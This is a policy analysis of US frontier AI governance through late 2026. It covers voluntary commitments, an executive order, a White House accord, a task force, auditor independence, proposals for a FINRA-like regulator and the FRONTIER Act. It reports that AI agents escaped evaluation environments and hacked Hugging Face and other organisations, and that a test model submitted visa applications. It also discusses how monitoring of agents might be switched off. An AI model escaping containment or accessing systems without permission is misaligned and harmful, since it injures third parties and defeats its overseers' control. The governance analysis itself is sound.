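In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The accord of September 2026 also relies on promises, and only one of its six signatories, Elon Musk's xAI, had not made the earlier ones.

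### The 2023 commitments

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities with help from outside experts, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish a report on every significant new model. The other two, broader commitments were to study risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

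The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text set no date for such regulation, and the White House assigned nobody to check on the companies in the meantime.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of this checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, the promise to guard model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

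The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero there.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 hardly develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of poor security, but it shows how little outsiders could verify. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies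 report on their progress, for instance after six months.

### An order that ruled out licensing

According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the next round began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

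Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", though press accounts often describe this period as a month before release. The government helps choose these partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

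Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the framework as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, from public access. They returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

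OpenAI then agreed to the government's request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress doubts that this was voluntary, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Lawfare makes a similar point in the title of its piece.

Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on 4 August, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates urged the president to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's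 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). As long as the text stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed it.

### Agents that got out of the test environment

That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later published an account of how the agents had coordinated. OpenAI's models also compromised various other institutions around the world, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

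Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

The 2023 commitments did not address this danger directly. They asked companies to test models before a major public release, but in this case the tests themselves caused the harm. Government access under the June framework might also have come too late, because it was tied to a model's release to outside partners, and an agent can escape months before that.

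On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hack. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails. In the terms used for the other cases, this was a failure to enforce. People inside the company knew about the problem, and the public learned of their warnings only through a leak.

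Political pressure was considerable by then. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump had recently suggested that the government would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice.

### What the companies signed

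On the day the New York Times published its report, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this one.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

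- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

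The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

This structure resembles the four roles that developers must assign under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already signed that chapter, so relatively little in the accord was new to them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The accord probably matters more for Meta, which had rejected the European code.

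The European and American texts differ most in the consequences for companies that do not comply. The AI Office can demand documents and the Commission can impose fines. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its only mention of future legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch.

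### The task force and its deadlines

Trump had talked of appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force of government officials called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists other members, including Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

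Clayton knows this kind of regulation well because he oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC. William O. Douglas held the same job when he promised to keep a shotgun behind the door in case the industry failed to regulate itself.

The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February 2027, counted from that day. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

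Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not explain how they would respond.

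The accord itself contained no dates. In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
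| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check the company's compliance | Hardly, since the company need only "aim" to hold the meeting |

These dates are an improvement on 2023, when the companies had no deadlines. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have six weeks before the task force's 120 days run out. Officials may therefore have to decide how to treat the industry before they have seen any audit results.

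### Who could declare a company in default?

The accord provides only one of the four parts of a residual role, an industry lead, and that part is incomplete. The companies have agreed to meet and set standards, but they have no joint body that could adopt a rule and enforce it against a member. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects them to create a self-regulatory organisation with Clayton's tacit approval. Others want Congress to establish one by statute.

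The accord sets no trigger for government intervention. Even the carmakers' loose interim range gave the Commission a number to check, while "over time" gives officials nothing comparable. The accord also doesn't say who would judge whether the companies have done enough. Clayton's working group is the obvious candidate, but nobody has publicly given it a standard of adequacy or a duty to decide whether the companies meet one.

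The consequences depend on the kind of failure. A missed deadline would be the easiest to notice. If a signatory had no auditor on 1 January, journalists could ask for the auditor's name and the task force could publicly criticise the company. The task force could not fine the company under the accord, and the other five signatories could not expel it.

A weak rule would be harder to identify. Suppose a company adopts minimum standards in January that require staff to review an agent's activity once a week. An agent can do a lot of damage in a week, but the accord requires only "robust" controls, so the company could claim to comply. The task force would need its own benchmark to dispute that claim.

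A company's failure to follow its own rules would be the hardest problem to find out about. An auditor might discover, for example, that the company had switched off its monitoring to speed up a test. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but none of the four steps requires anyone to tell the government or the public. Michael's reporting system may catch incidents, but a company that ignores an audit may go a long time without an incident. At Peach Bottom, INPO could take its criticism to the regulator, whereas the last resort under the accord is the company's own board.

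Even if the task force concluded that a company had failed, the accord gives it no fallback power. Congress would have to pass a law to make the steps binding, and it is at an impasse over AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus there as "elusive". On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. These statements suggest that p, the probability of a federal law in the simple model from the carmakers' case, is low.

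The industry's political donations could lower public trust further. Some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, received in 2025 came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave US$25 million with his wife that year, according to The Straits Times. The donations give the public a reason to want someone outside the White House to do the judging, though they do not show that the money shaped the accord.

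### Who audits the auditors?

The external auditor is the only outsider in the accord's four layers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai gives the example of a developer that hires an auditor and agrees on a narrow scope for its tests. If the auditor issues a favourable report, customers may take it as approval of the whole system, although the auditor never examined the main risks. An auditor that had also helped to design the controls would be assessing its own work. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria, undergo independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, obtain accreditation.

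Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her argument is still sound. NERC's physical security standard requires a reviewer unaffiliated with the site's owner, and the original Responsible Care programme shows what can happen without an outside check. The accord falls between the two, because the company must bring in an outsider but may choose and pay that outsider itself.

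Stricter rules on auditors could also exclude the people best able to tell whether an agent can escape, if an early accreditation scheme were built around financial auditors. Desai herself writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that professional auditors know how to assess controls and evidence, and that neither skill is enough alone. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models.

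### The case for a modest start

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord by saying it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, also described it as only "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because nobody yet has a settled method for auditing a frontier model, and a law written in September 2026 might have fixed a poor one in place. A board committee that receives an unwelcome audit report will also find it harder to claim ignorance later, even if no official sees it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation,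 but one that leaves questions unanswered. The companies also accepted the December deadlines only nine weeks after signing, which gives the case for this approach some support.

Critics do not think a pledge is enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

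The 2023 commitments are a further reason for doubt. They too were meant as a bridge to regulation, but more than three years later Congress had passed no law to replace them, and the White House secured another set of promises. The new promises are narrower and have had dates since December. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish evidence that they have kept their commitments, but the new ones do not require this.

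The response lag is also growing. The Hugging Face incident was public by early August 2026, and no binding federal rule had followed by early December, at least four months later.

### Powers outside the accord

The government and the states have other powers over the six companies, and these may do more than the accord to make its promises credible.

Export controls are the government's fastest tool. The Commerce Department did not need Congress or a public comment period to remove Anthropic's models in June. But the power is hard to use precisely. Withdrawing a model stops public use but would not necessarily stop the developer from testing it internally, and the agents escaped during internal testing.

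It also gives companies little reason to keep their promises in the accord unless doing so makes a withdrawal less likely. Suppose a company that ignores the accord has a 20% risk of temporarily losing its best model, which would cost it 1,000. The company would spend up to 180 on compliance if that cut the risk to 2%, but no more than 20 if the risk fell only to 18% because officials mostly act on other concerns. The administration has not publicly linked export controls to the accord. The Center for American Progress also notes that the government had earlier acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate a contract for classified systems, which had nothing to do with audits.

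The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

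This power could make the accord partly enforceable. A company might be deceiving customers if it tells them an independent auditor has checked its controls when the auditor saw almost nothing. But the FTC would have to choose to bring such a case, and its chairman helps lead the task force. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

State laws come closest to a fallback because their duties do not depend on the accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the companies' first deadlines. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish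 safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, whereas the European Commission can impose fines of 3% of turnover.

Illinois goes further on audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A signatory covered by this law would have had to hire an auditor by then anyway, so the accord's most demanding promise mainly moves that expense earlier.

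Private lawsuits add some pressure. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer access law through the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. A court could award damages without deciding whether OpenAI kept any voluntary promise.

Congress could remove part of this fallback by overriding state AI laws, which it has already considered doing. Companies could now cite the accord as evidence that state rules are unnecessary. If Congress overrode those rules without imposing federal duties in their place, the six companies would still lead on safety but would face less pressure to do it well.

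## Proposals for a supervised self-regulatory body for frontier AI

The White House accord gave six companies the lead on safety, but it did not create a joint body to write rules or require any official to judge the results. Plans for both already existed. Between April and July 2026, the legal researcher Mark Thomas, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each backed some version of a FINRA for frontier AI, a specialist regulator that would draw on the industry and answer to a federal agency.

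### Four versions of the idea

Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, made the first proposal in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee, explaining that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under his proposal, every developer would have to belong to one body and follow the same rules, and an antitrust exemption would let them lawfully agree on safety measures.

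Thomas originally wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's regulator and give each member firm a seat on the board. In July he proposed that members elect the industry's representatives instead, so that no company would be guaranteed a seat it could use to push for rules in its favour. He also proposed that the supervisor develop out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. An independent agency had become much less appealing because, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove such an agency's leaders at will. Thomas therefore relies on the private body's board, which the president could not remove, to limit political influence.

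Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal Bessent had helped develop. Officials hoped to replace June's improvised interventions, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both called excessive, according to Claims Journal (2026).

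| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of frontier models, with 10²⁶ as a temporary threshold | Developers whose models pass certain benchmarks | Not public |
| Funding | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, no agency named | SEC |
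| Board | Independent majority of two or three seats | Independent directors and industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Power over releases | Models must pass safety tests, even for internal use | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Voluntary review at first, later a compulsory test | Unclear |

Thomas's levy would fall on cloud companies and other suppliers of computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million a year, excluding the cost of running tests. By comparison, FINRA's annual budget is $1.3 billion.

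The Bessent plan would let both Wall Street firms and AI companies help set the standards. Banks are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, so they could offset some of the developers' influence. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The plans differ most in how soon anyone could stop a release. Under Google's plan, each developer would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework, and confirm this to the FARO before releasing a materially new model. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, companies could correct problems before the auditor finished the report,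 and only the FARO would receive it. These protections make sense for trade secrets and security flaws, but an auditor who sees only the standard documents may never learn that staff ignored the procedures they describe. Tests of the models themselves would begin only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would voluntarily share each model for up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis sets no date for making the tests compulsory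 and doesn't say who would decide that the process was ready.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. From its first day, the agency would have the power to block a release without waiting for an industry body to fail.

### Request, deadline, replacement

Thomas has the most fully developed trigger. To keep the industry body from stopping at the statutory minimum, he combines FERC's power to order a proposal with the SEC's power to rewrite one. The procedure would work as follows:

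1. The supervisor asks for a rule on a specific topic within the body's legal remit. The public can comment on the request.
2. The body has until a deadline set by statute to respond. Its technical staff draft the rule, with help from employees on loan from developers, and its board votes on the draft.
3. The supervisor approves the draft, edits it or sends it back, and must give reasons.
4. If the body has not responded adequately, the supervisor puts its own rule into effect. The courts can settle disputes.

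The procedure covers two of the three kinds of inaction, since the deadline exposes a missing rule and the supervisor can replace a weak one. Thomas gives the supervisor two more powers to address the third, a rule that nobody enforces. It could act against a developer without waiting for the body, and it could punish the body for neglecting its duty to enforce.

Thomas does not specify the length of the deadline, define an adequate response, or set a time limit for the supervisor's own rule. The larger gap is that no event obliges the supervisor to request a rule in the first place. FERC could have ordered a winter standard in 2011 but waited until after a deadly storm, and a supervisor with Thomas's powers could be just as slow. One remedy would be to require the supervisor to request a rule, or publish its reasons for not doing so, within a fixed time after a serious incident.

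### An example: models used only inside a company

Developers use their newest models internally, for instance to write code or run experiments, before releasing them. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so a check just before release would have come too late. Thomas's proposal explicitly covers models in internal use, whereas Google's attestation and Hassabis's 30-day review depend on a release.

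Suppose the supervisor requests a rule on how developers must isolate and monitor such models, and gives the body a 90-day deadline, as FERC gave NERC after the Metcalf attack. If the body and the supervisor work as fast as NERC and FERC did, the supervisor will approve the rule about eight and a half months after requesting it.

If the body submits nothing, the supervisor has to write the rule. That took Australia's eSafety Commissioner almost 13 months after she refused two codes. At that pace, the rule would arrive about 16 months after the request, and developers would gain seven and a half months by staying silent. They would lose only their influence over the details, unless the supervisor's rule was stricter than their own would have been. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had released Fable by June, so a developer could build and use several new models in that time.

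The supervisor could remove most of this advantage by starting its own draft on the day of the request. But it would need people who could write a technical rule for frontier models, and the main argument for an industry body is that government cannot easily hire them. Thomas's fallback depends on the quality of the supervisor's staff, which is one reason he wants to build on CAISI instead of starting with an agency that has never tested a model.

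A weak draft would cause less delay under Thomas's proposal than at FERC, because the supervisor could change the draft itself. If the body proposed that staff review the agents' logs once a week, the supervisor could replace that review with continuous monitoring and an automatic shutdown, and approve the rest of the text. It would still have to defend the change in court if a developer sued.

Once the rule is in force, a developer might switch off the monitoring to finish a test sooner. The body's examiners would look for this in their audits, and if the developer disputed their finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. If the body dropped the case to protect a powerful member, the supervisor could take action against the developer directly. Thomas's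 April article gives a similar example in which a developer releases a model without completing the required tests for biological risks, the industry body does nothing, and the agency sues to suspend the model.

Thomas also expects developers to want enforcement against their rivals, because any given rule burdens some of them more than others. This is plausible when the burden is uneven, but less so when the whole industry benefits from leniency, as Nasdaq's market makers did when the NASD ignored their quoting convention. Monitoring of internal models could be such a case, since every developer would like its own research to go faster.

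The small number of members both worsens and eases this problem. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while the AI body might have a dozen. Thomas acknowledges that each member would have great influence and that the body would need strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. But officials could watch a dozen companies far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers, though they would still need information from inside those companies. Thomas wants each developer to appoint licensed safety officers who could warn the body's board directly, but he does not propose a similar channel to the supervisor.

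### Several licensed regulators instead of one

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators compete to regulate AI companies. Government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements and check that its clients follow them. Government would audit the regulators and could suspend or revoke their licences if the outcomes were poor.

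In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposes a voluntary system. Developers that join a government-licensed private body and meet its standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. If the body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and its members would lose that protection.

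Both systems fall back on replacing the regulator, whereas Thomas's supervisor replaces the rule. One advantage of competition is that a regulator with a better testing method can win clients without first persuading an industry-wide board. Another is that government doesn't need the expertise to write every technical requirement. But government still needs to know whether the outcomes are acceptable, which is difficult for catastrophes that have not yet happened, because a regulator could have a perfect record whether its clients were safe or just lucky.

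Thomas makes a related objection to regulatory markets. To check that private auditors produce valid results, government would have to develop and run its own tests, which would duplicate the auditors' work. He also doubts that developers would police one another under the private governance model. The threat that all members could lose their legal protection gives developers a reason to join a strict body, but the threat is weaker when a body has few members, because they lose little by leaving it.

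Frontier AI would probably support only a few regulators. With twelve developers and three regulators of equal size, each developer would supply about a quarter of its regulator's income and could threaten to move to a more lenient one. Officials might hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence because doing so would leave four developers without a regulator. Thomas's single compulsory body would prevent developers from switching to a more lenient regulator, but they also could not leave if it became slow or captured.

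### How small a role the Constitution allows

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American law, Congress may let a private organisation help regulate others only if a government agency has real control over it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

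A US horse racing case tested how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, and could not change the text or reject a rule because it disagreed with the policy. In November 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled this arrangement unconstitutional because it gave the private body the final say over the rules. Congress amended the law the following month to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. This power closely follows the SEC's power over FINRA.

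The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in March 2023. The Fifth Circuit accepted the rule-making system in July 2024 but objected to enforcement, because the private authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC was involved. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with the Fifth in September 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and told the two courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which it had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helped run.

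*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* also concerned enforcement. FINRA had started a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, and expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had run out, finding that Alpine was likely to win its private-delegation argument on this point. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it let FINRA continue the proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

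These cases explain much of Thomas's design. His supervisor must approve every new rule, even an undisputed one, and can edit the text because some courts have treated that power as necessary. It can also enforce the rules itself and hear appeals. The penalties in his April plan included a bar that could stop a developer from operating. If the body could impose that penalty before any official reviewed it, a court that followed *Alpine* might well block it. The July version is legally safer because it leaves the heaviest penalties to the supervisor.

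The doctrine may therefore prevent government from staying out until a private body fails, the minimal role William O. Douglas compared to a shotgun behind the door. If the body's rules have the force of law, government has to approve them first and be able to review serious penalties. Companies can still set voluntary standards without any official's approval, as they do under the White House accord, because nobody has to obey those standards.

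This also affects how fast a body could act. Hassabis wants to update the tests every quarter. Once a model has to pass them before release, a new test works much like a new rule, and the supervisor may have to approve it. Thomas's April plan would let minor changes, including updated benchmarks, take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them. FINRA uses a similar fast track for minor changes, but a test that keeps a company's main product off the market might not count as minor.

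Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, the part of the Constitution that controls who may appoint federal officers. In Morgan's view, FINRA's staff exercise executive power when they examine firms and enforce federal law, yet nobody appointed them as the clause requires. Closer supervision would not answer this objection. Morgan wrote the piece for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise and had made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

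If courts accepted that argument, the independence Thomas wants for his board would make it legally vulnerable, because its members would largely choose their own successors and only they could remove a colleague. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent directors in the statute, but Congress cannot appoint federal officers. The supervisor could appoint the board instead, as the SEC appoints the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. That would weaken the protection from political control that Thomas wants the board to provide.

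Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas is more sympathetic to private expertise. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that government lacks the knowledge, speed and research capacity to evaluate frontier models alone, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. He considers this a serious but incomplete argument for delegating substantial authority, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and its supporters may not fully recognise the constitutional barriers.

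### A standards body without a supervisor

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the new body working before the end of the year. A White House draft order to create a public-private regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before government became more involved, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of reporting by The Information.

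OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

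SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Accrediting auditors could fill a gap in the White House accord, which does not specify who is qualified to audit. The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

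Government asked industry to go first, as it would under a residual role, but it set no deadline and announced no consequence if the three companies failed to agree. SAFA would also lack compulsory membership, which Thomas's answer to competition depends on, so a developer that found SAFA's standards too costly could stay out.

Thomas sees a way to strengthen such a body before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. CAISI could approve the resulting standards, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. Losing government contracts is a milder penalty than a ban, but officials could impose it without a new statute.

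### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bill before Congress, takes a different approach. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

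The bill creates no self-regulatory body. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, developers' duties would increase with their size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents |
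| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Also give a licensed private verifier continuing access to assess its safety measures |

The verifiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resemble the licensed regulators proposed by Hadfield, Clark and Ball, except that government would set the minimum requirements. The bill would also compel the largest developers to take part, whereas Ball would make participation voluntary. A verifier must lose its licence if models it has checked turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong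 reason to report weaknesses in writing, although developers still pay them.

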